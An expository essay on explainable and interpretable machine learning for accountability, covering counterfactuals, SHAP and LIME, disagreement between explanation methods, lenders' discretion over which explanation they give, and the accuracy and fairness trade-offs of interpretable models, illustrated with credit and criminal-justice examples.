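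The explanation also depends on the choice of reference. If the lender compared her with someone who had high debt but no late payment, the explanation would attribute the refusal entirely to the late payment under model A. It would attribute nothing to either factor under model B, because a lender using that model would refuse both people.

### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two lenders. Model A's lender could tell her that she would have got the loan without the late payment, while model B's would have to mention both faults. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different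 result next time, without having to learn how the model works.

To find a counterfactual, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The target y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the altered application is from her real one. The program raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points because one search can settle on a change that is better than similar changes but not the best overall. Different results can also give the applicant several options.

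Somebody has to decide what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute difference between people's values for input k and the median value of that input. If MADₖ is £10,000 for income, a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. Adding up absolute changes also favours explanations that alter only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

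A poor choice of distance measure can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to be average. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When the program treated a grade point and an exam point as equally large, its answer was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, above the usual American maximum of 4. After the researchers adjusted for the spread of each input, the answer was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

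Nobody could follow this advice, but it is evidence about the network. If a counterfactual includes a change to a person's race, the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race. The program's counterfactuals never changed the race of white students, even though the same network produced their predictions. A lender therefore cannot clear itself of discrimination by producing counterfactuals that mention only income. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend statistical analysis of many decisions rather than explanations of single ones.

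### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin points out that a separate explanation must differ from the original model somewhere, and LIME's error on model A is one such difference. She considers it a more important problem that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them.

Rudin's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest. By her account, the news organisation fitted a linear model that used race to explain COMPAS, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its score falls steeply during people's twenties and then levels off, a straight line will fit it badly. If black defendants are also younger on average,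 the linear model can reduce its error by giving weight to race, even if the real formula doesn't use it.

Rudin would call such results summaries or trends instead of explanations. The distinction matters to a forum because a developer accused on the basis of an imitation can truthfully deny that its own formula works that way. COMPAS may still treat black defendants unfairly, since a score can disadvantage a group without using race as an input. Investigators would have to compare how the groups fare to test for that, but they need the formula itself to establish whether it uses race.

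Mittelstadt and colleagues agree with Rudin about imitations. They compare such models to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer knows roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but a loan applicant who receives a LIME explanation doesn't know where that explanation fails. Unlike Rudin, they doubt that an explanation has to be a second model. They draw on a review of research in philosophy and psychology, which found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. People also expect one or two causes, not all of them, and they ask follow-up questions. A counterfactual suits this kind of conversation, and a program can compute the alternative case exactly.

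Telling the applicant that model A would have lent to her without the late payment leaves out part of the model, but it is true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that are supposed to predict the model's output for every input, and this one describes a single alternative case. The Shapley values of 0.5 were also correct, although they did not help the applicant.

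An explanation can be true but of little use if it answers the wrong question. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a single alternative case may not help someone judge whether a decision was justified. For example, the applicant refused under model A might be told about the late payment but not that reducing her debt would also have changed the decision.

Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want explanations to be interactive, so she could ask about her debt next. If the model had only two yes-or-no inputs, she could learn the whole model by asking about the three other possible applicants. Fifty such inputs allow more than a million billion possible applicants, so she would have to guess which few questions matter, and the lender would have to be willing to keep answering.

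### How much one explanation rules out

Nobody can ask for an explanation of every decision, so it matters what people can infer about a model from the explanations they get. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically. Someone may know what kind of model a lender uses and what it decided in one case. Many models fit that description, and they can make different predictions about other people. An explanation is informative in this sense if there is a nonzero chance that, for a random sample of people, it rules out some pattern of predictions that was possible before.

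Suppose an applicant to one of the two lenders knows that it refuses people with both faults and accepts people with neither. The lender could be using model A, model B, a rule about late payments alone or a rule about debt alone. A rule about one fault would give that fault a Shapley value of 1 and the other 0, so when she sees 0.5 and 0.5, she can rule out both single-fault rules. The explanation is informative by this definition, even though she still cannot tell whether correcting one fault would be enough.

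With more flexible models, even this modest gain can disappear. A decision tree of unlimited depth can have leaves so small that each applicant is a special case. Günther and colleagues prove that a SHAP explanation of one decision by such a tree does not restrict what the tree could predict for any finite random sample of other people. The same is true of additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. For these models, SHAP recovers each curve's contribution to the applicant's score, but the curves can take almost any values elsewhere.

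SHAP becomes informative about a decision tree if the recipient knows a limit on the number of splits along any path. A tree with limited splits per path has a limited number of leaves, so it cannot have a separate leaf for every person. Explanations that report how steeply the output rises or falls with each input are uninformative about smooth models in general, but they also become informative if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be and how quickly the steepness can change.

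Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If the alternative case is the nearest one with a different outcome, it is informative even for very complicated models, because every closer case must get the original decision. An applicant who knows that £45,000 is the nearest successful alternative can conclude that £44,000 would have failed. But the search programs used in practice do not guarantee that they find the nearest case. Without that guarantee, she learns only that £45,000 would have worked, and £46,000 might still fail. She can conclude more if she knows that the model is a tree of limited depth, or if she knows how fast the score can change and the lender reports the score at £45,000.

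The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not solve the problem. These results also hold when the developer is honest and the program computes every value perfectly.

The theorems set a strict standard because they concern what someone can rule out with certainty. Few developers would knowingly use a model that lends at £45,000 and refuses at £46,000, and an auditor who considers such jumps unlikely could learn something from an explanation that counts as uninformative under the theorems. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, and say that explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data. The standard is lenient in another respect, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all about a tiny group of similar people.

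A forum should ask a developer for more than the explanation. The developer could disclose how deep its trees are or how quickly its scores can change, and let an auditor verify this. This would give people some grounds for applying an explanation to cases beyond the one it describes. It would not make the model readable, because a tree of depth twenty can have more than a million leaves.

### How practitioners read the tools

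Even a faithful explanation shows only how the model behaves, but people often take it as evidence about the world. A SHAP explanation of the unrepaired pneumonia model could correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

Researchers make this mistake too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 percent treated the explanations as evidence about real relationships, such as what makes customers leave. In leading journals the figure was 16.1 percent.

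To find out how misleading this is, they created 81 artificial datasets in which they knew the true effect of every input. On average, the explanations often got the direction and relative importance of the inputs right, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. The main cause was correlation between inputs, which lets models rely on different inputs and still be almost equally accurate. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. Wang and colleagues found that explanations were more trustworthy when the models in the set relied on the same inputs, so a developer could train several models and compare them before drawing conclusions.

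People who build models also misread explanations of them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and the others used the curves of an interpretable additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. The participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four noticed the age problem. One said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

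That participant was using the interpretable model, so interpretability does not prevent this kind of misplaced trust, though it may reduce it. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people using the additive model read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found the task less demanding. About half the participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Few participants in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tools.

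A later experiment suggests that ready-made charts can discourage people from investigating for themselves. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a similar dataset and model. Practitioners without interpretability tools had to write code or search for their own methods. Those given static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, which weakens the hope that people will get at the truth by asking follow-up questions. These results combine SHAP with an interpretable model, so they are not evidence that either is worse.

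Misunderstandings like these can spread from the developer to the people it answers to. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a data scientist whose stakeholders found some importance scores counterintuitive. He reminded them that models do not approach data as humans do and use "a lot of complex math". The stakeholders might have spotted a real error, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma, but his answer gave them no way to find out.

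## Who chooses which explanation is given?

Under the original point score, the applicant's late payment counted 2 points against her and her high debt counted 1, just enough for a refusal. The lender could truthfully tell her either that she would have got the loan with lower debt or that she would have got it without the late payment.

If she hears about the debt, she can pay some of it off and apply again. She may also check which income figure the lender used and catch any mistake in it. If she hears only about the late payment, which she cannot undo, she has no reason to ask about her income. A lender that wants her as a customer might prefer to mention the debt, while one that wants to avoid an argument might prefer to mention the late payment.

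Any organisation that gives an account of itself has to leave things out. A forum can usually ask about the omissions, but a borrower who cannot read the model doesn't know what to ask. This gives the lender, whose conduct is in question, a good deal of control over the evidence against it. That control grows with the number of inputs to the model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a common type of black-box model on German Credit, a public dataset with 20 facts about each borrower. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

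### How often do explanation methods disagree?

The lender can also choose between explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared whether the methods gave the same top inputs, ranked them the same way and agreed on whether each one counted for or against a person. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists did not mind that LIME and SHAP produced different numbers, since the two measure different things.

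Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of inputs that appear in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same direction. Signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs. Suppose SHAP's top three inputs for a borrower are late payment, debt and account age, while LIME's are debt, late payment and income. Feature agreement is 2/3 because the lists share two of their three inputs, but rank agreement is 0 because neither shared input has the same position in both.

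The researchers applied six explanation methods to models of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Feature agreement, which measures the overlap between two methods' lists of top inputs, was higher, but the data had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German Credit and still more on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

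*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent study of credit, also finds partial agreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across all borrowers, but LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. If a regulator asked a lender using this model which input mattered most, the lender could defend either method's answer.

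Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because each is designed to answer a slightly different question. Somebody therefore has to choose between them, and data scientists have no agreed way of doing so. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations. Some preferred a method because its theory seemed better or its paper was newer, and others preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution and two suggested measuring fidelity. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because people may discard the explanation that would have revealed a surprising fault.

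### When the lender and the borrower want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom is harmless, even useful, in what they call a cooperative context, where everyone wants the same thing. For example, a developer debugging its own model can try several methods and learn from each. A borrower who was refused a loan and suspects discrimination is in an adversarial context, because the lender knows she may use its explanation against it.

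They argue that only a true explanation can help a borrower challenge a decision or do better next time. But they say a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can hold the lender to one. The lender can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and can defend each choice as reasonable. For example, two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of a typical borrower's counterfactuals for one model also worked for another. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that some inputs' SHAP rankings changed from one credit-card model to the next. Explanations can vary like this even when developers are honest, though developers can also make them misleading on purpose.

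The experiments show that lenders can choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues did not study what lenders do with this freedom, but infer from their incentives that they will abuse it. A bank also earns money from good borrowers, so it has some reason to give useful advice to people it narrowly refused. Their argument is more convincing when a lender fears a lawsuit.

A decision can lack a single reason even when the model is interpretable. The point score is completely readable, yet there are two equally true reasons for the refusal. Unlike with a black box, an applicant who has the formula can find both herself.

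### Can a decision-maker justify anything?

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how much protection people get from a requirement that each reason be simple, true and relevant. They used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County and imagined an organisation that defends each prediction of high or low risk with a statistic about past cases. It might point out that people with the same charge and the same number of past convictions reoffended significantly less than defendants in general. The statistic could use one or two facts, but not race, sex or age.

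In 68 percent of the 1,235 test cases, the organisation could find one true statistic supporting a high-risk label and another supporting a low-risk label. The researchers also simulated a system that assigned the labels by race. The organisation could justify 88 percent of that system's decisions, compared with 91 percent of COMPAS's and 83 percent of decisions made at random.

Defendants who compared their justifications would notice contradictions, but might not know how to interpret them. Zhou and Joachims checked how often the other people to whom a justification applied had received the same decision. The average was 61 percent for the racist system, 67 percent for COMPAS and 66 percent for an imaginary system that always predicted correctly. Simple reasons have exceptions even when the system is perfect, so no obvious cut-off would expose the racist system.

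These justifications described past defendants, not the model's calculation. LIME and SHAP have to use the model's actual outputs, which leaves a developer less freedom to choose an explanation, so the 68 percent figure does not apply to them. The experiment still shows that a court should not accept a reason merely because it is true and sounds relevant.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, similarly complain that post-hoc methods are "insincere-by-design". They compare these methods to a clerk whose judge has just refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to admit this and say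 only that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

Babic and Cohen consider a reply from Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people are owed a justification, which need not be the actual reason. On this view, a bank may cite an applicant's low credit score if that would be a legitimate ground for refusal, however its model reached the decision. Babic and Cohen answer that people who ask for a reason want to know what really led to the decision. They seem right about accountability, because the racist system in Zhou and Joachims's experiment could produce a legitimate-sounding ground for most of its decisions, and a forum that accepted those grounds would never discover the real one.

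The comparison with the clerk is less fair to counterfactuals, because a program finds them by running the model itself. Babic and Cohen also treat giving different explanations to different applicants as a sign of insincerity, but a lender with a readable rule list would honestly give different reasons to people refused under different rules. Their objection is strongest against LIME and other simplified models. Under the simplified formula in their invented law school example, a student with an entrance exam score of 175 appears to need a grade average of about 3.0, but the real model requires at least 3.4.

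### Who depends on whom?

A true counterfactual can still give its author power over the person who receives it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child-protection agency whose algorithm rates a child at high risk. The agency tells the parents what would change the rating, such as stopping drinking or moving to a new home. They have little choice but to obey, and they cannot judge whether the advice makes sense or whether an easier change would have been enough. The advice offers them a way to keep their child while giving the state control over how they live. Pamuk adds that because counterfactuals take the system's rules for granted, they place responsibility on the individual.

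Pamuk argues that publishing more about the system would not solve this, because most people cannot use technical information, including the output of LIME and SHAP, without experts to interpret it. Those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about the tool it uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, releasing data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against black or poor families, and Pamuk argues that the affected families have had no public forum in which officials had to defend its design.

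People depend on experts in most disputes with large organisations, and a family can benefit from having an expert on its side. This dependence is more troubling when the only experts work for the developer. Pamuk's alternative is for officials to justify the whole system publicly, including its purpose, the errors they accept and who gains or loses. Officials could also be selective about the reasons they give. But journalists, protesters and people at hearings can challenge a public justification in ways that one family cannot challenge a private one.

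### Can safeguards limit the choice?

A regulator could stop lenders from picking a method case by case by fixing one in advance. It would then need grounds for preferring that method, and tests of fidelity do not provide them because they can disagree about the same explanation. One test keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the lender names only the late payment. The explanation fails the first test because the applicant scores 2 and gets the loan when her other facts are made harmless. It passes the second because she scores 1 and gets the loan when the late payment is removed.

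*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that the right test depends on what people will use the explanation for. It also examines an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons it gives refused borrowers, and finds that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. Settling on one method is still worthwhile, because the regulator can choose it publicly before anyone knows which borrowers it will favour. But this would not stop a developer from choosing a model that produces convenient explanations.

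Another option is to use several methods and trust only what they agree on. *XALIGN* (2026) tried this on credit data and found that the methods agreed about the effects of loan duration and the amount borrowed, but not fully about age. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are closely related, as two versions of SHAP are. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, and choose how much agreement they want. That may make the model easier to use, but a forum could no longer treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

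It seems better for someone other than the organisation to produce the explanation. Zhou and Joachims simulated auditors who built their own justifications. When the auditors could include race, the share of people who received the decision that a justification implied rose from 62 to 92 percent for the racist system, but only from 67 to 69 percent for COMPAS. This was the clearest warning sign in their experiments. The auditors found it without an explanation from the organisation, but they needed the case records, the decisions and the idea of testing for race. A system that discriminated less blatantly would produce a smaller rise.

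An outsider can check whether an explanation matches the model only if she can run the model on cases of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions about men and women on her own data. Such testing is a good way to find discrimination, but it helps an individual borrower less because, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out, one cannot assign blame for a particular decision from evidence about a system's overall performance.

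Access to the model could help her too. She could try her application with less debt, then without the late payment, and learn that either change would have been enough, in effect producing her own counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care that the examiner designs the tests. Their case is therefore stronger against explanations that the lender selects than against post-hoc explanation in general.

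### What can the developer of a readable model still choose?

Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to leave less room for manipulation, but in 2022 they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. A lender that uses a readable score can still mention only a late payment when it explains a decision. But if the formula is public, the lender's choice of explanation matters much less, and most of its remaining discretion is in how it designs the score.

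Babic and Cohen's law school example shows how much discretion a developer can have, although they use it to recommend readable models. The school predicts each applicant's law school grades from her college grades and exam score, and admits her if the prediction is at least 3.7. She can check the arithmetic and work out what she would need to get in next year. But the school chose to predict grades rather than, for example, her chance of passing the bar exam. It also chose to ignore everything else about her and to set the cutoff at 3.7. She can see these choices in the formula, but not the reasons for them.

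The developer may also have several readable rules to choose from. Suppose the lender's score and a second rule each classify 850 of 1,000 past borrowers correctly. Under the second rule, the lender would ignore debt and refuse only people who have both a late payment and a new account. The lender cannot choose between the two on accuracy. The applicant has a five-year-old account, so she would have received the loan under the second rule. She cannot discover this from the formula used to refuse her, because the developer discarded the alternative before she applied.

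The British A-level algorithm of 2020 shows how people can challenge an algorithm when they know the reasons for its design. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, combined each school's past results with students' rankings within the school. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk notes that such students would have learned from a counterfactual that they should work harder, while a list of the variables would have left people unsure whether the pattern of losses was a flaw. But the government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Critics could connect those aims to the harm done to state school students, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both left their posts.

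## What does an interpretable model cost?

A lender that switches to an interpretable credit score gives its customers reasons they can dispute, but it may also make more mistakes about them. If the score predicts worse than the black box it replaces, the lender will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who will default. Most of the debate about the disadvantages of interpretable models is therefore about accuracy.

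Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age, income or number of arrests. She argues that neural networks and other complicated methods usually do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules, if the data is well prepared. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and points out that the chart isn't based on data.

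Some of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The team had free-text repair tickets, cable accounting records going back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. When they ran different algorithms on a fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1 percent. They gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, then preparing the data again. Their most accurate models were small ones with meaningful inputs. Benchmarks usually don't measure this benefit because they test every method on the same fixed data.

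In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin found that interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's example from criminal justice is a rule list that a program called CORELS produced from the Broward County data:

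1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list wrongly flags and wrongly clears defendants about as often as COMPAS does, although COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs and requires an expensive licence.

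A short list of inputs also reduces clerical errors. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 3 percent of forms with only age, sex and prior offences. Many errors would not change the prediction, but Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. But Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning predicted reoffending no better than interpretable models did, which suggests that interpretable models can be as accurate for this task at least. Even though the three rules match COMPAS, a court might reject the first one because it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record.

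Older research on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that the statistician David Hand compared methods on a popular collection of datasets in the 2000s and found that simple models often had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complicated ones.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

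Both kinds of model have improved since Rudin wrote. Billa and colleagues tested their sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 that required predicting a number and 79 that required choosing between two classes. For each method and dataset, they split the data in four ways, tried up to 50 settings and measured performance on records held back from training. They kept the models fairly small, for example by limiting decision trees to six questions on any path.

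The choice of interpretable model affected accuracy considerably when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines did best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Plain linear models and decision trees did worse. A developer who chooses the simplest formula can therefore lose accuracy even relative to other interpretable models. For two-class predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

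Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off, but they did not test any black boxes. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) built an additive model out of small neural networks, one for each fact about the customer and one for each chosen pair of facts. They report that it beat both traditional actuarial methods and leading machine learning methods in most of their tests. However, they were testing their own method, and Rudin warns that researchers have an incentive to tune rival methods badly, which can exaggerate small differences.

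For tabular data, the usual black-box alternative is a set of boosted trees, often hundreds of them, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. Unlike in an explainable boosting machine, each tree can combine many inputs. A newer alternative is the tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial datasets. A lender can give it a table of past borrowers and a new applicant, and it will predict the applicant's outcome without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), these models often outperform boosted trees, but researchers understand very little about how they make predictions.

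Estimates of how much tabular foundation models improve on boosted trees vary. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN, one of the leading models, with the boosted-tree program XGBoost on 49 datasets. TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, or 20 to 40 more correct predictions per 1,000 people. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark, TabArena, in which a recent version of TabPFN performed much better than carefully tuned trees. But *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested four datasets and found gains of less than 1 point in most cases.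 On one dataset, a foundation model was 1.7 points behind XGBoost.

Dataset size explains some of this variation. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN's relative advantage over CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, tended to shrink as the number of borrowers grew. CatBoost predicted default better on only one dataset, which had 307,511 records. Medical data show a similar pattern. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759. TabPFN was ahead on small diabetes and heart disease datasets, but by less than the scores varied between repeated tests.

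These figures compare two kinds of black box. If good additive models roughly match boosted trees, as the earlier evidence suggests, a developer who chooses an additive model may give up 1 to 4 points of accuracy on small and medium-sized tables. The loss on large tables is harder to estimate. Foundation models lose their advantage there, but boosted trees have more data to learn from, including combinations of three or more inputs, which an additive model leaves out. Rudin's view that the difference is usually insignificant is therefore less secure in 2026 than it was in 2018, when the comparison did not include tabular foundation models.

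Even a 2-point rise in accuracy would give a bank with a million applicants 20,000 more correct predictions. But the accuracy gap varies so much between datasets that a general benchmark can't show how large it would be for one bank. *General Pitfalls* advises developers to start with a linear model or a small tree, move on to additive models, and measure the gain at each step.

Rudin has suggested making something like this compulsory. One of her proposals would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, because it lets a forum decide whether a known loss of accuracy is worth accepting. But a developer that wants to keep its black box has little reason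 to try hard to make an interpretable model accurate, so somebody else would need access to the data to check the reported accuracy.

### Images and text

Image models are much harder to make interpretable. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a point score cannot weigh it, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Text raises a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and large neural networks now handle most demanding language tasks. Babic and Cohen expect that in medicine and some other fields, requiring interpretable models would sometimes mean using less accurate ones. They would rather accept that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations that appear to avoid it.

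Rudin hopes to narrow the gap with neural networks that base their predictions on examples. To identify a bird, such a network compares parts of the new picture with typical parts it has picked out from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities to reach a prediction. The comparisons are the network's actual calculation, and Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But a person can follow only the last stage. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so someone who sees that it has matched two heads may not know whether it matched their colour, shape or lighting.

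The accuracy of a black box on images can also be misleading. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient. The network could be much less accurate than it was in testing if a hospital bought different equipment. Some of the accuracy lost by using a readable model may be misleading in the same way, as it was in the pneumonia data, where a model scored better because it treated asthma as protective.

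### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin explains the success of simple models with an argument about Rashomon sets, which take their name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set is:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Here f* is the most accurate model available, and ε is the extra error that the developer will accept. Suppose a boosted-tree model classifies 860 of 1,000 past borrowers correctly, and the lender will accept a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy. The set then contains every model that gets at least 850 right, including the readable point score from the earlier example and the alternative rule that ignored debt. A tolerance of 1 point is reasonable because chance alone can easily shift the result of a test on 1,000 people by a point in either direction.

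When the number of records is limited, many models will fit them almost equally well while making different predictions about particular people. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains some that simpler functions can approximate well, and so it probably contains some simple models. She suspects that such large sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

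This hypothesis is about what is likely, so it does not guarantee that a good simple model exists for a given task. It is hard to imagine, for example, a short rule that recognises sparrows from pixels. Even when such a model exists, the developer has to find it. More data may also shrink the set of models that fit equally well, because it reduces the uncertainty that allows there to be many.

The argument also concerns only average error. Two models in the set can treat the same person differently, as the two lending rules did, and one may disadvantage a particular group much more than the other. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

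### Can simplicity make a model less fair?

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, simplifying a model makes it both less accurate and less fair than it could be. Yet people often support interpretable models in the hope that they will be fairer, since anyone can check them for bias.

They imagine an organisation, such as a college or lender, that ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share from the top. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Once all the other facts about a person are known, group membership makes no difference to how well that person will do, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the facts that predict success. More exactly, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who share a set of facts rises with the prospects that go with those facts.

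A simple model, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells using some facts about them and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short decision trees and models that drop some inputs both work this way. At least one cell must contain people with different prospects, since otherwise the model has simplified nothing. The proof also assumes that different groupings of applicants never happen to have exactly the same average.

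Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants have a steady job and ignores their savings. It has 100 applicants with steady jobs:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 50 | 15 | 95% |
| Without savings | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The lender predicts that 88 percent of the 100 people will repay. If it has money for only 15 loans, it must choose among them at random, and on average 30 percent of the loans will go to the disadvantaged group. It could instead start with the 15 people from the disadvantaged group who have savings. Then 95 percent of the loans would be repaid, and all of them would go to the disadvantaged group. If it had money for more loans, it could continue with the other 85 people in random order and would never do worse on either measure than if it had chosen everyone at random.

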